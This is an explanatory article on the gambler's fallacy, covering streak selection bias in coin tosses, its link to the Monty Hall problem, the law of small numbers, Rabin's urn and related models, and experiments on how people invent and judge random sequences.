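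Suppose Jack circles toss t, and t is not the last toss. The k tosses before it must all be heads, or he would not have written it down. Now compare two sequences that differ only at toss t. If toss t is a head, the next toss also follows k heads, so Jack wrote that one down too. If toss t is a tail, he cannot have written down any of the next k tosses. He has fewer results to choose from when toss t is a tail, so he is more likely to circle it. By Bayes' rule, which revises a probability in the light of evidence, the fact that he circled toss t makes a tail more probable than before. If t is the last toss, its result does not affect how many results he can choose from, and the probability of a head remains p. Averaged over all the tosses he might circle, the probability of a head is therefore below p.

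Cut the Knot's *A Search for heads and Its Consequences* works through the case of three tosses as a puzzle. If Jack circled the second toss, the first was a head. If the second was a tail, it was his only choice. If it was a head, he could have circled the third toss instead and would have done so half the time. The odds are therefore 2 to 1 in favour of a tail, and the chance of a head is 1/3. If he circled the third toss, the chance of a head is 1/2. He is equally likely to circle either toss, so the overall chance of a head is the average of 1/3 and 1/2, which is 5/12.

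The solution assumes that Jack circles one of his results at random. If he always circles the first result he wrote down, the chance of a head is exactly one half, as the table of eight sequences confirms. He can make that choice without looking at any later toss, and so can a gambler who sees a head and bets on the next toss. The bias arises only when someone picks a toss after seeing what followed it.

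### How large the bias is

In four tosses, the proportion of heads after a head averages 40.5 per cent. In 100 tosses, Miller and Sanjurjo's formula gives 49.5 per cent, so the bias for single heads has almost disappeared. It shrinks much more slowly for longer streaks. Cultural Cognition's *Key Insight* (2015), a blog post on the result, gives 46 per cent after three heads in 100 tosses, and Miller and Sanjurjo give about 35 per cent after five heads.

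The bias in 100 tosses is so large because few results go into the proportion. Only 95 tosses have five others before them, and each of these follows five heads with probability 1/32, so Jack writes down about three results on average. Often he has only one or two, and a single tail can bring the proportion down to zero. In an endless sequence, the proportion settles at one half, as the law of large numbers requires.

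Miller and Sanjurjo use the bias to design a lottery ticket that looks fair at 5 dollars. The seller tosses a coin four times and records each toss that follows a head. The ticket pays 10 dollars if more than half of the recorded tosses are heads and nothing if fewer than half are. If exactly half are heads, or no tosses were recorded, the seller starts again with four new tosses.

Of the sixteen possible sequences, four win: HHHH, HHHT, THHH and TTHH. Six lose: HTHT, HTTH, HTTT, THTH, THTT and TTHT. The other six lead to a new set of tosses. The ticket therefore wins four times in ten and is worth 4 dollars. The four winning sequences contain eight recorded heads and one recorded tail, while the six losing ones contain seven recorded tails and no recorded heads. A wide win pays the same as a narrow one, so the extra heads add nothing to the payout. Miller and Sanjurjo (2016) add in their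 working paper *Surprised by the Gambler's and Hot Hand Fallacies?* that someone who knows that tosses are independent may pay more for the ticket than someone who commits the gambler's fallacy.

The same bias can make a forecaster look skilled. Suppose someone predicts the daily ups and downs of a share price that moves at random, and may choose the days on which to predict. By predicting a reversal after every streak, the forecaster can expect a success rate above one half over three months, but this strategy has no expected profit at even odds. In the three-toss example, someone who bets one unit on tails after each head has an average success rate of 7/12, but wins four bets and loses four over the eight sequences. The average success rate gives a sequence with one bet the same weight as a sequence with two, while each bet contributes equally to the total winnings.

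### The link to Monty Hall

In the Monty Hall problem, a contestant chooses one of three doors, one of which hides a prize. The host, who knows where the prize is, opens a different door with nothing behind it and offers the contestant the chance to switch to the remaining door. Most people think switching makes no difference, but it wins two times out of three.

A bridge lesson from District 13 of the American Contract Bridge League explains this by counting 300 games in which the contestant chooses door B. The prize is behind each door 100 times. When it is behind C, the host has to open A all 100 times. When it is behind B, the host can open A or C, and opens A about 50 times. So the host opens A about 150 times, and in 100 of those games the prize is behind C. Bridge players call this the principle of restricted choice, which says that a person's choice is evidence for the possibilities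 in which they had no alternative.

Miller and Sanjurjo (2019), in *A Bridge from Monty Hall to the Hot Hand*, show that the same principle explains streak selection bias. Jack is like the host because he has seen the whole sequence before he circles a result. If the second of his three tosses was a tail, he had to circle it, just as the host has to open A when the prize is behind C. If it was a head, he could have circled the third toss instead, just as the host could have opened C when the prize is behind B. The odds are 2 to 1 in both problems because of how someone with full knowledge made the selection. If the host opened a door at random and happened to reveal no prize, switching would win only half the time.

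### What the newspapers got wrong

The result attracted wide press coverage when it first circulated in 2015. George Johnson wrote in the New York Times that a hit in a purely random sequence should lead to another hit less than half the time. Ten days later, in the same paper, Binyamin Appelbaum wrote that in series of four tosses just 40.5 per cent of heads, on average, are followed by another head. The computer scientist Dan Gusfield objected to both articles in *Hot Hands, Streaks and Coin-flips: Numerical Nonsense in the New York Times* (2018). He explains that the sixteen possible sequences of four tosses contain 24 tosses that follow a head, and 12 of those are heads.

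The 40.5 per cent is the average of fourteen percentages, one for each sequence in which a head has a toss after it. Gusfield compares this to splitting American houses into those with more than 30 bathrooms and the rest, finding the average for each group, and then averaging the two answers. This gives about 17 bathrooms per house, because the few mansions count as much as all the other houses together.

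Gusfield is right about the newspapers. Someone who tosses a coin four times and repeats this a million times will record about 1.5 million tosses that follow a head, and about half of them will be heads. About 875,000 of the sequences will include at least one such toss, and the percentages of heads calculated separately for each of these sequences will average about 40.5%. Appelbaum also wrote that heads-heads is less common than heads-tails in an average series of four tosses, but each occurs 12 times in the sixteen possible sequences. Heads-heads does appear in fewer of the sequences, 8 compared with 11 for heads-tails, because of the clustering described above. The Wall Street Journal made the same mistake as the Times but corrected it the next day by asking for the average percentage instead of the percentage of all flips.

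Miller and Sanjurjo did not make this mistake. They state that the chance of a head on any toss is one half, and in an online discussion Miller called it a mistaken intuition to treat the average proportion as an unbiased estimate of that chance. Their mathematics has also held up. Rinott and Bar-Hillel's *Comments on a Hot Hand Paper by Miller and Sanjurjo (2015)* (2015) restates the main point more simply and gives another proof of the formula for single heads.

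Gusfield goes too far, though, when he writes that the average of 40.5 per cent has nothing to do with the probability of a head after a head. The 40.5 per cent is the probability of a head on a toss selected in a particular way, as a game in his own essay shows. A computer tosses a coin four times and picks at random one of the heads among the first three tosses, starting again if there are none. Bob then bets a dollar at even odds on the toss that followed that head. If he bets on tails, he wins 59.5 per cent of the time and makes an average of 19 cents a game.

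He also treats whether to average over sequences or over tosses as a choice of model, on which reasonable people can differ. That is fair when there are many sequences to pool. A single record of 100 tosses gives only one proportion, so both methods produce the same number. If the tosses are independent, the proportion of heads after three heads in a row in such a record averages 0.46, so a proportion of exactly one half is slightly higher than chance predicts. Researchers who had compared basketball players' shooting records with one half therefore had to re-examine their data.

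## The view that people expect small samples to resemble large ones

A long record of fair coin tosses is about half heads, in no particular order. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman argued that people expect a short record to look the same way. In 1971 they called this belief the law of small numbers, an ironic play on the law of large numbers. After three heads, someone who holds the belief will think a tail is due, because three heads and a tail seem more typical of a fair coin than four heads.

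Kahneman and Tversky (1972), in *Subjective Probability*, set out the wider theory that people can seldom calculate the probability of an event, so they judge it by how representative the event is. A sample is representative if it resembles the population it comes from and also reflects the process behind it, which for a coin means looking random. People expect chance to be unpredictable but fair in every part of a series as well as in the whole, which Kahneman and Tversky call local representativeness. If short stretches of tosses did balance, a tail would be more likely after a run of heads.

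A question Tversky and Kahneman asked in 1971 tests this belief without involving streaks. The average IQ of a city's eighth graders is 100, and the first child in a random sample of 50 has an IQ of 150. What average should one expect for the whole sample? The answer is 101, because the other 49 children should average 100. *Inference by Believers in the Law of Small Numbers* (Rabin, 2000) reports that many people answered 100, and that when other researchers repeated the question in 1984, 13 of 22 people said 100 and only three said 101. For 100 to be right, the other children would have to average slightly less than 99, as if to make up for the first.

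### Birth orders and marbles

Most of the 1972 evidence came from short questionnaires that about 1,500 Israeli high-school students filled in. One question described a survey of all the families with six children in a city. In 72 of them, the children were born in the order girl, boy, girl, boy, boy, girl (GBGBBG). Students had to estimate how many families had the order BGBBBB. The two orders are about equally likely, so a good estimate is about 72. The median estimate was 30, and 75 of the 92 students who answered this question thought the second order was rarer.

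The students may have misread the question as comparing all families with five boys and one girl to all families with three of each. There are 6 birth orders of the first kind and 20 of the second, so the answer under that reading would be about 22. To check, Kahneman and Tversky asked the same students about BBBGGG and GBBGBG, which both have three boys and three girls. The students judged the tidier BBBGGG to be significantly less likely, so they were paying attention to the order.

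The same doubt is harder to dismiss in a question about marbles. Students were told that twenty marbles are shared at random among five children, Alan, Ben, Carl, Dan and Ed, and were asked whether 4, 4, 5, 4, 3 would come up more or less often than 4, 4, 4, 4, 4. The even split is 1.25 times as likely, but 36 of 52 students chose the uneven one. Kahneman and Tversky attribute this to the even split looking too orderly to be random. They also note that the students answered as if it made no difference which child got five marbles and which got three. There are 20 ways to choose those two children, so a split with one five, one three and three fours is 16 times as likely as the even split, and on that reading the students were right.

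A much larger set of answers came from the Zenith radio experiments, which invited American listeners to guess a sequence of five symbols, each one of two kinds, that a panel was supposedly sending by telepathy. A 1938 analysis of more than a million guesses found far more correct answers than chance predicts for some targets and far fewer for others. Listeners did well when the target looked random, because they tended to guess sequences that looked random.

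### Why sample size seems not to matter

If people judge a sample by how closely it resembles the population, the sample's size should not affect their judgment, because size is not a feature of the population. Kahneman and Tversky told Stanford undergraduates about two hospitals, one with about 45 births a day and the other with about 15, and asked which recorded more days in a year when over 60 per cent of the babies born were boys. The smaller hospital should have about 55 such days and the larger about 25. Of 50 students, 10 chose the smaller hospital, 12 chose the larger, and 28 said the numbers would be about the same.

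Training in statistics does not remove the belief. At meetings of mathematical psychologists and of the American Psychological Association, Tversky and Kahneman told attendees about an experiment on 20 people that gave a statistically significant result (z = 2.23). They asked how likely it was that another 10 people would give a significant result on their own, by a one-tailed test. The median answer was 0.85. If the effect is as large as it appeared, the expected z for 10 people is 2.23/√2, or 1.58, just short of the 1.645 needed, so the probability is a little under one half.

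Another of the 1972 results fits the law of small numbers less well. Separate groups of students estimated how often the number of boys among 10, 100 or 1,000 babies would fall in each of eleven ranges. The three sets of estimates were practically the same, as the theory predicts, but they were too spread out even for 10 babies. Their variance was 0.048, about right for five babies and nearly twice the correct figure for ten. These students expected lopsided splits more often than they happen, whereas a believer in the law of small numbers should expect them less often.

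The form of the question may be responsible, since it offered eleven ranges and invited people to put something in each. Benjamin, Moore and Rabin (2017) paid people for accuracy in *Biased Beliefs About Random Samples* and found both errors. Participants overestimated how often short sequences of coin tosses would be balanced and underestimated how often large samples would be close to half heads. So people seem to expect balance in short sequences but not in long ones, where the belief would be true.

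### Sequences that people invent

Gamblers see one toss after another, so experiments on whole sequences bear more directly on the fallacy. These experiments usually measure the alternation rate, the share of outcomes that differ from the one before, which averages one half for a fair coin. *Making Sense of Randomness* (Falk and Konold, 1997) collects results from studies in which people tried to make up random sequences. Their average alternation rates ranged from 0.56 to 0.63.

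The psychologists Amnon Rapoport and David Budescu had people simulate 150 tosses of a coin or draws from a shuffled pack. According to Rabin, only about 4 per cent of the groups of four successive outcomes were all the same, compared with an expected 12.5 per cent for a fair coin. People also became less likely to repeat an outcome as a run grew, doing so 46 per cent of the time after a single occurrence, 38 per cent after two in a row and 30 per cent after three or more. About 70 per cent of the participants alternated too much, about 15 per cent too little, and the rest were inconsistent.

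Falk and Konold warn against reading these percentages as what people believe about coins, because someone could recognise randomness accurately and still be unable to produce it, just as many people cannot draw a scene that they would recognise at once. Memory is one possible obstacle. A person who tries to keep heads and tails equal over the few choices they can remember will alternate too much. Someone with no memory of earlier choices would produce independent outcomes without trying.

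People also alternate less when being predictable costs them money. When Rapoport and Budescu had people play such a game against an opponent, the alternation rate fell from 59 to 53 per cent in one experiment and from 58 to 52 per cent in another. In a study by the psychologist Yaakov Kareev, 48 per cent of college students who invented ten tosses gave exactly five heads and five tails, but only 33 per cent did so when they guessed the results of ten real tosses. Ten real tosses split evenly about 25 per cent of the time. The excess alternation and even splits shrink in these versions of the task but remain, so part of the excess probably comes from the difficulty of inventing sequences.

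### Sequences that people judge

In 1975 Ruma Falk asked people to judge finished sequences, which avoids the problem of having them invent their own. The sequences had 21 symbols and alternation rates from 0.1 to 1, and people rated how random each one looked on a scale from 1 to 20. Average ratings were highest at 0.6, and sequences at 0.6 or 0.7 seemed more random than those equally far below one half, at 0.4 or 0.3. She found the same preference with grids of black and white squares, where chance produces patches that people take for a pattern. The preferred rate is also close to 0.6 in most of the other judgment studies that Falk and Konold list.

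Sequences with high alternation rates usually have short runs, so these results do not show which of the two features people notice. Scholl and Greifeneder (2011) varied them separately in *Disentangling the effects of alternation rate and maximum run length*. In their first experiment, 32 students at the University of Mannheim rated 72 sequences of 21 symbols, described as coin tosses. The alternation rate was 0.4, 0.5 or 0.6, and the longest run was three, four or five. Over two experiments, the alternation rate consistently affected the ratings, though the size of its effect depended on the longest run. The longest run had a small and less reliable effect, which is some evidence against the view that the fallacy is simply a dislike of long streaks.

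Evidence is mixed on whether one mistaken idea explains both how people invent random sequences and how they judge them. Falk found moderate correlations between the same people's results on different tasks, but another researcher found low correlations or none. In a further study, people were more likely to call a sequence random if another person had made it up than if it really was random. The judgment results are therefore better evidence of a false belief than the invented sequences are, though people are not asked for the chance of a head on the next toss in either kind of task. A later section covers whether they think that chance has changed.

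### Guessing what came before

The belief also affects guesses about the past. In 2009, Daniel Oppenheimer and Benoît Monin described a retrospective gambler's fallacy, based on three studies in which people thought an event that seemed rare came from a longer series than one that seemed common. If people expect short series to look typical, a run of heads suggests to them that many tosses came before it.

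Suppose someone walks into a room and sees the next five tosses of a fair coin all land heads. The chance of this is 1/32 however many times the coin has already been tossed, so the run is no evidence of how long the game has been going on. A friend's report that five heads in a row had come up at some point in the evening would be some evidence of a long game, because more tosses give such a streak more chances to occur.

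### Rabin's urn

Representativeness is too loose an idea to predict how much more likely a tail should seem after a run of heads. The economist Matthew Rabin turned it into a numerical model. The person in his model thinks that outcomes are drawn from an urn with a fixed number of balls, in proportion to the true probabilities, and that each ball stays out once drawn. Laplace used the same urn to explain why expectant fathers worried about other people's sons.

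Someone who expects small samples to resemble large ones can be modelled as treating coin flips like draws without replacement from an urn of ten balls, five marked heads and five marked tails. After three heads, two of the seven remaining balls are heads, so this person puts the chance of another head at 2/7, or 29 per cent. The table compares the urn model with the sequences that Rapoport and Budescu's participants invented.

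| Heads in a row so far | Chance of another head, ten-ball urn | Repeats in invented sequences | Fair coin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4/9, or 44% | 46% | 50% |
| 2 | 3/8, or 38% | 38% | 50% |
| 3 | 2/7, or 29% | 30% (three or more) | 50% |

The agreement is close but should not count for much. The size of the urn is adjustable, and the error shrinks as balls are added, disappearing when there are infinitely many. The urn also has to be full when the streak begins, and Rapoport and Budescu had already devised a similar urn to describe sequences that people make up.

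Believing in the urn also distorts what people infer about skill. If a performer succeeds half the time, the believer thinks the chance of three successes in a row is 5/10 × 4/9 × 3/8, or 1/12, when it is really 1/8. For a better performer, who succeeds 80 per cent of the time, the believer's figure is 8/10 × 7/9 × 6/8, or about 0.467, when the true one is 0.512. Both estimates are too low, but the one for the average performer is proportionally much further off, because each success removed is a larger share of those left. If the two types are equally common, three successes in a row should raise the chance that a performer is the better type to 80 per cent, but the believer puts it at 85 per cent.

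A believer in the law of small numbers can therefore come to expect a streak to continue. In Rabin's example, a financial analyst is equally likely to be bad, average or good, with successful years 1/4, 1/2 or 3/4 of the time. The believer treats each year as a draw from an urn of four balls, which Rabin assumes is refilled after every two draws to keep the mathematics manageable. After two successful years, the believer thinks the analyst is good with probability 3/4, but the correct probability is 9/14, or about 64 per cent.

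The believer's forecasts for the following year can be worked out from the same figures:

| Successful years so far | Believer's chance of success next year | Correct chance |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 44% | 58% |
| 2 | 69% | 64% |

After one success the believer expects a reversal, because the urn now holds one fewer successful year. After two, the urn has been refilled, so the believer no longer expects a reversal but still overrates the analyst. The abrupt change from 44 to 69 per cent comes from refilling the urn on a fixed schedule, which Rabin admits is highly artificial.

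Other consequences depend less on the schedule. If every analyst is average, a quarter of them will have two good years in a row and a quarter will have two bad ones, but a believer with four balls expects only a sixth of each. The believer will conclude from a table of recent results that some analysts are skilled and others hopeless, and may pay for worthless advice.

Rabin describes this as a mistake in reasoning but points out that the equations allow another interpretation. People might understand independence but underestimate how common independent processes are, which would lead to nearly the same predictions.

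### Two fallacies from one belief

Rabin and Vayanos (2010), in *The Gambler's and Hot-Hand Fallacies*, replaced the urn with a model in which the believer learns from a long series of results. Their running example is a mutual fund, an investment fund whose managers come and go. The fund's return in period t is s, the managers' average ability is θ and their luck is ε:

sₜ = θₜ + εₜ

θₜ = ρθₜ₋₁ + (1 − ρ)(μ + ηₜ)

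The number ρ, between 0 and 1, is the share of managers who stay from one period to the next. The long-run average ability is μ, and η is the amount by which the newcomers differ from it. Luck is really independent from one period to the next, but the believer thinks that it reverses:

εₜ = ωₜ − αρ(εₜ₋₁ + δρεₜ₋₂ + (δρ)²εₜ₋₃ + …)

Here ω is the part of luck that the believer accepts as independent. The number α, whose true value is zero, measures how strongly the believer expects good luck to bring bad luck afterwards, and δ measures how slowly this expected effect fades for older results. Both α and δ are multiplied by ρ because the believer expects luck to even out for each manager separately, and so expects fewer reversals in a fund that often replaces its managers.

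With a coin known to be fair, the chance of heads is the same on every toss, so ρ is 1 and θ is constant. Only the third equation matters, and the believer commits the gambler's fallacy. Rabin and Vayanos estimate α at about 0.2 and δ at about 0.7 from sequences that people made up in Rapoport and Budescu's study. If the last three results were each one unit above average, the believer expects the next to be below average by 0.2 × (1 + 0.7 + 0.49), or about 0.44 units.

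A fund is different because the believer does not know how much managers vary. Suppose that they are all equally able, so that every streak is luck. The believer sees more long streaks than reversing luck would allow and looks for an explanation. One is that new managers arrive in every period. With ρ = 0 the expected reversals vanish, and the believer predicts the returns correctly for the wrong reason. Someone who knows that managers usually stay for a while cannot accept this explanation, and so settles on the lowest ρ that seems possible, r, and concludes that managers differ in ability. For small α, the believer's estimate of the variance of ability approaches

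α × (1 + r)² / (1 − r²δ) × the variance of ω.

If r is 0.6, with α and δ as above, this is about 0.68 times the variance of ω, whereas the true variance of ability is zero.

Each good return now makes the believer think both that better managers have arrived, which raises the forecast, and that luck is due to turn, which lowers it. The second effect is stronger at first but fades faster, so after a short streak the believer expects a reversal. As the streak continues, the older returns still raise the believer's opinion of the managers but add little to the expectation that luck will turn, so the believer begins to expect more good returns.

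The derivation is sound and explains why the same person might bet against a run on a roulette wheel and back a fund with a good record, but it is not evidence that people reason this way. Rabin and Vayanos acknowledge that the model matches the coin experiments by construction. Its estimates of α and δ come from sequences that people made up, so if those sequences partly reflect how bad people are at producing random ones, the real belief is weaker than 0.2. The results also describe beliefs after a very large number of observations, which few investors or gamblers have.

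An experiment that Ward Edwards published in 1961 gives this view some support. He had 120 air-force trainees predict a series of 1,000 signals of two kinds without telling them the probabilities or how the series was generated. Edwards found the gambler's fallacy in the first 200 trials and the opposite pattern in the last 600. Rabin and Vayanos infer that the trainees saw more long streaks than they expected and came to believe in a hot hand. In an earlier, more cautious reading, Rabin thought that when the two signals were equally likely, the trainees tended to predict a repeat even in the first 200 trials, and trainees who did not know the probabilities had a good reason to do so.

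In *Predicting Outcomes in a Sequence of Binary Events*, Rao and Hastie (2023) reviewed other explanations for how people predict such sequences and still preferred Rabin's version of the law of small numbers.

### Randomness as a failure to find a pattern

Falk and Konold proposed a different explanation of the preference for alternation. They borrowed from the mathematical theory of complexity, in which a sequence is random to the extent that no short program can reproduce it. On their account, people try to encode a sequence compactly, and it seems random to them if they fail.

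Their measure of difficulty counts the runs of a single symbol in a sequence and adds two for each stretch that alternates. HHHTTT scores 2, one for the run of heads and one for the run of tails. HTHTHT also scores 2, because it is a single alternating stretch. HTTHTH scores 4, with one for the first head, one for the two tails and two for the alternating HTH. Kahneman and Tversky had said that HTTHTH is the only sequence of six tosses that looks really random, apart from versions of it that swap heads with tails or run backwards.

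Long runs make a sequence easy to encode, and so does perfect alternation. The hardest sequences to encode have short runs in no regular order, so they alternate somewhat more than half the time. In three experiments, Falk and Konold found that measures of encoding difficulty predicted how random a sequence seemed better than its objective randomness did. Kahneman and Tversky had similarly observed in 1972 that random-looking sequences take the longest to describe in words, because they offer few chances to use shortcuts such as "four Ts".

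Both accounts predict the same ratings, but they differ on how long a judgment should take. Complicated sequences should take longer to judge if people try to encode them, but should be quick to judge if people compare them with a mental picture of randomness. In a test of these predictions, forty students at the University of Florence chose between pairs of eight-symbol strings as fast as they could. Half looked for the string that a random process had produced, and the other half for the one that came from a rule.

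The two groups made nearly the same choices. When a simple string appeared beside a complex one, the first group picked the complex one as random 89.5 per cent of the time, and the second picked the simple one as regular 88.1 per cent of the time. But students looking for a rule tended to take longer when both strings were complex, while those looking for randomness took about the same time whatever the complexity. People may therefore use resemblance to recognise randomness and encoding to search for order. A 1985 experiment, in which people judged one 20-symbol sequence at a time, produced a different pattern of response times, so the result may depend on the task.

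The encoding account also explains the gambler's fallacy less completely. It explains how random a finished sequence looks, but a gambler at a roulette table already knows that the wheel is random. To favor red after a run of black, the gambler must also expect the next spin to keep the sequence looking random, and that expectation is the law of small numbers.

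## The view that intuition reflects the short sequences people see

The law of small numbers is a name for a mistaken belief, and it does not explain where the belief comes from or why years of watching coins and dice fail to correct it. In 2009 the psychologists Hahn and Warren proposed that the intuition comes from experience and matches it fairly well. People see only short stretches of outcomes, and in such stretches unbroken streaks are missing more often than mixed patterns. On this view, gamblers who commit the gambler's fallacy are right about which patterns turn up in a short record but wrongly apply this to the next toss.

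### A window of four tosses

Suppose someone watches 20 tosses of a fair coin. Short-term memory holds about four items when people cannot rehearse them, so the observer remembers roughly the last four outcomes at any moment. Each new outcome replaces the oldest, so over 20 tosses the observer sees 17 overlapping four-toss patterns. Because streaks cluster, some patterns are more likely than others never to appear among those 17.

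| Pattern | Waiting time in tosses | Share of 20-toss records without it |
|---|---|---|
| HHHH | 30 | 52% |
| HTHT | 20 | 36% |
| HHTH, HTHH, HTTH | 18 | 31% |
| HHHT, HHTT, HTTT | 16 | 25% |

Swapping heads and tails leaves these figures unchanged. Hahn and Warren think only the larger differences shape intuition, so they expect people to treat unbroken streaks as the rarest patterns, perfect alternations as the next rarest, and all the others as about equally common.

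The differences depend on how the window moves and how long the record is. Every pattern would have the same chance of appearing if the window moved in separate blocks of four, or if the record were exactly four tosses long. In a very long record, every pattern is almost certain to appear. Reimers (2017), in *Randomness in binary sequences*, points out that the observer's memory matters too. Someone who counts every appearance will find HHHH and HHHT equally common, but someone who notes only whether each pattern came up will not. Streaks are easy to undercount. A person who remembers TTHHHHHHTT as two tails, six heads and two tails has stored one streak, although HHHH occurs in it three times.

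A rough calculation shows how such a memory could produce the fallacy. In 20 tosses, the chance of seeing HHHT at least once is 75 per cent, and the chance of seeing HHHH at least once is 48 per cent. Someone who has just seen three heads and mistakes these chances for how often each pattern occurs would put the chance of a tail at 75/(75 + 48), or 61 per cent.

The same observer would struggle to tell a coin from Laplace's urn. If someone empties an urn of ten red and ten blue balls one ball at a time, the chance of never seeing four reds in a row is 54 per cent, close to the 52 per cent chance of never seeing four heads in a row in 20 coin tosses. Farmer and colleagues argue from similar simulations that people who confuse the two processes may do so because the two look much the same in limited experience.

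Farmer and colleagues also write that short sequences alternate more than the long-run average, which would explain why people alternate too much when they invent sequences. This part of the theory is weaker, because any toss after the first has a one-half chance of differing from the one before, so the alternation rate averages one half at every length. Miller and Sanjurjo note that the excess appears only if people's experience is restricted to records that look typical. Among ten-toss records with exactly five heads, for example, the rate averages 5/9, or 56 per cent. People would have to remember the balanced records and forget the rest, which comes close to assuming the law of small numbers.

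### Two minutes of real tosses

If the intuition comes from seeing short sequences, seeing longer ones should weaken it, even when the outcomes are the same. Farmer and colleagues tested this on 118 students and staff at the University of Manchester. Each participant made up 200 coin tosses and rated how likely a fair coin was to produce each of ten sequences, which had alternation rates from 0.1 to 1. The participants then watched 200 real tosses, one every 0.7 seconds, and repeated both tasks.

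Everyone saw the same 200 outcomes in the same order. The outcomes came in two blocks of 100 for 39 people, twenty blocks of ten for 40 people, and forty blocks of five for 39 people, with pauses of about a second between blocks. A pause cuts any streak that spans it, so a window of four outcomes could show HHHH at most 194 times in the blocks of 100, 140 times in the blocks of ten, and 80 times in the blocks of five.

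Before watching the blocks of tosses, participants invented sequences that alternated about 60 per cent of the time and contained a streak of three followed by a reversal twice as often as a streak of four. A fair coin produces the two equally often, so its ratio of fours to reversals is 1. Participants' ratio rose by 0.35, to 0.77, after blocks of 100, but by only 0.05, to 0.45, after blocks of five. After blocks of 100 or ten, both the alternation rate of the invented tosses and the rate that people judged most random moved towards one half. Neither changed significantly after blocks of five.

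Farmer and colleagues suggest that people learned nothing from blocks of five because these resemble their everyday experience of coins. They also see the result as a problem for the law of small numbers, since long blocks look most like what its believers expect and yet changed people's intuitions the most. That second argument is doubtful, because someone who expects every short stretch to balance would be more surprised by the unbroken streaks in a long block than by anything in a block of five, and so would have more to learn from them. The experiment shows that seeing unbroken streaks changes the intuition, but not that a shortage of streaks created it. Participants repeated the tasks straight away, so it is also unclear how long the change lasted.

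When asked directly at the end, 80 per cent of participants said they would bet on tails after five heads, but only 27 of the 118 said that tails was more likely. Three quarters of those who would bet on tails said that both outcomes were equally likely, and 87 per cent of all participants found it counterintuitive that a run of heads does not favour tails. The 27 who thought tails more likely had alternated no more in their first invented sequences than the other 91, so the alternation rate is a poor guide to who explicitly holds this belief. The figure of 27 may be too low, because participants answered after watching a real random sequence and inventing two of their own.

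### Two ways of counting patterns

Warren, Gostoli and colleagues (2017) compared invented sequences with a fair process in two ways in *A Re-Examination of “Bias” in Human Randomness Perception*. Twelve undergraduates watched 600 random ones and zeros in blocks of 20, counting vowels in a list of words between blocks, and then produced 600 digits of their own in the same way. The researchers examined every set of four consecutive digits, including overlapping sets, in the resulting 360 sequences of 20.

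They first calculated the share of sequences that contained each of the 16 possible patterns at least once. These shares closely tracked those of a fair process, with a correlation of 0.971. But the average number of times each pattern appeared did not match. A fair process produces every pattern 1.06 times per sequence on average, while the students produced each unbroken streak only about 0.7 times and ten of the other 14 patterns too often.

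Most of the shortfall comes from long streaks. A real sequence occasionally contains a run of eight or nine identical digits, which counts as five or six overlapping streaks of four, and the students rarely produced runs that long. Warren and colleagues argue that the average is a poor measure because the few sequences with such runs dominate it. They also checked that the correlation of 0.971 was not trivial by simulating coins with quite small biases, which matched the fair process less well.

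Even so, a high correlation can hide a strong habit of ending runs. In a second experiment, 72 people invented sequences before and after watching a random one. The researchers fitted a simple model that picks digits at random except after three identical digits in a row, when it switches with a fixed probability. The best-fitting probability was about 0.77 before people watched the random sequence and 0.62 afterwards, compared with 0.5 for a fair coin. Ending a run of three about three times in four produces the kind of sequence that the gambler expects from the wheel.

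Whether people seem biased depends partly on the measure of randomness used. *A comparative evaluation of measures to assess randomness in human-generated sequences* (Angelike and Musch, 2024) reports complaints that the many measures in use are subjective. Warren and colleagues concede that people are biased by the standard of an ideal observer, but regard the bias as a natural result of limited memory and well suited to the sequences people actually see.

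### The objection about the next toss

In 2010 Yanlong Sun, Ryan Tweney and Hongbin Wang objected that facts about missing patterns do not justify a bet on tails. Sun and Wang (2010) develop the point in *Gambler's fallacy, hot hand belief, and the time of patterns* by separating how often a pattern occurs from how long it takes to first appear. HHHH takes longer on average to first appear than HHHT, but that average is for someone who has not yet started tossing, so it has no bearing on the toss after three heads.

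Sun and Wang also put the remaining wait after three heads at 16 tosses for both patterns. That is right for HHHH, but HHHT needs only the next tail, which takes 2 tosses on average. Correcting the error doesn't justify the gambler's reasoning, because a bet on one toss is settled before the difference in waits matters.

They do accept that long waits may explain why people find streaks rare and remarkable. Streaks also help people notice that something has changed. If the chance of heads rises from 50 to 60 per cent, the average distance between appearances falls from 16 tosses to 7.7 for HHHH, but only to 11.6 for HHHT.

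In *Why three heads are a better bet than four*, Hahn and Warren (2010) replied to the original objection by showing that the game they had described, a bet that a pattern will appear in a limited run of tosses, can be profitable. At even odds over 20 tosses, a one-dollar bet on HHHT earns an average profit of 49 cents, while the same bet on HHHH loses an average of 4 cents. In *Postscript*, Hahn and Warren (2010) wrote that their critics now seemed to accept both foundations of the theory, that experience is finite and that patterns overlap, but might still not be persuaded that these make the gambler's fallacy a subtle error.

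Hahn and Warren are right about the bet on a whole record, but their critics are right about the bet on the next toss. It is still unclear whether people mistake one bet for the other. The experiments with invented sequences do not settle this, because participants did not have to learn what follows a streak. But an observer whose window contains HHH will see the next toss, and over many such occasions heads and tails split evenly. To learn the fallacy this way, people would have to remember which four-toss patterns had come up and forget how often each outcome had followed three heads.

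### Pattern frequencies against rules of thumb

If people's intuitions reflect how often patterns are missing from short sequences, people should do well when asked directly how likely a pattern is to appear. In *Perceptions of randomness in binary sequences*, Reimers, Donkin and Le Pelley (2018) asked 149 people online to rate the chance that a given string of tosses would appear at least once in a longer series. The series was 20 tosses long for four-toss strings, 30 for five-toss strings and 40 for six-toss strings.

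Participants' ratings bore little relation to the true chances. A string with a single tail is more likely to appear when the tail is at one end, because the string then can't overlap with itself. HHHT is therefore more likely to appear than HHTH, but participants rated HHTH higher. They also rated HHTT well above HHHT, though the two are equally likely. The gap between those two ratings was larger than the gap between the ratings of HHHT and HHHH, which do differ in likelihood.

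Three simple features predicted the ratings much better: how evenly the string divides into heads and tails, how often it alternates, and how hard it is to encode by Falk and Konold's measure. Together they explained 98 per cent of the variation in average ratings for four-toss strings and 92 per cent for six-toss strings. Adding the true chances did not improve the predictions. The four-toss data were 8.7 times less likely under models that included them, and the six-toss data 14.5 times less likely.

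Paying people and simplifying the question made little difference. In a second experiment, 151 people made 120 choices between pairs of five-toss strings and earned a cent whenever the chosen string appeared in 20 simulated tosses. In a third, 3,123 people each made one choice, betting on which of two strings would come first. They were right 51.5 per cent of the time, no better than guessing. The same three features predicted choices in both experiments, and a string's chance of appearing at least once helped predict choices only when one of the strings was an unbroken streak.

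That exception covers the pattern that matters most to Hahn and Warren's theory, and people did avoid unbroken streaks more than the three features predicted. But Reimers and colleagues suggest that people may simply see a bigger difference between no alternations and one than between one and two. The rest of the predicted order did not hold, since participants thought HHHHHT much less likely to appear than HTHTHT, although the theory ranks perfect alternation below every pattern except a streak.

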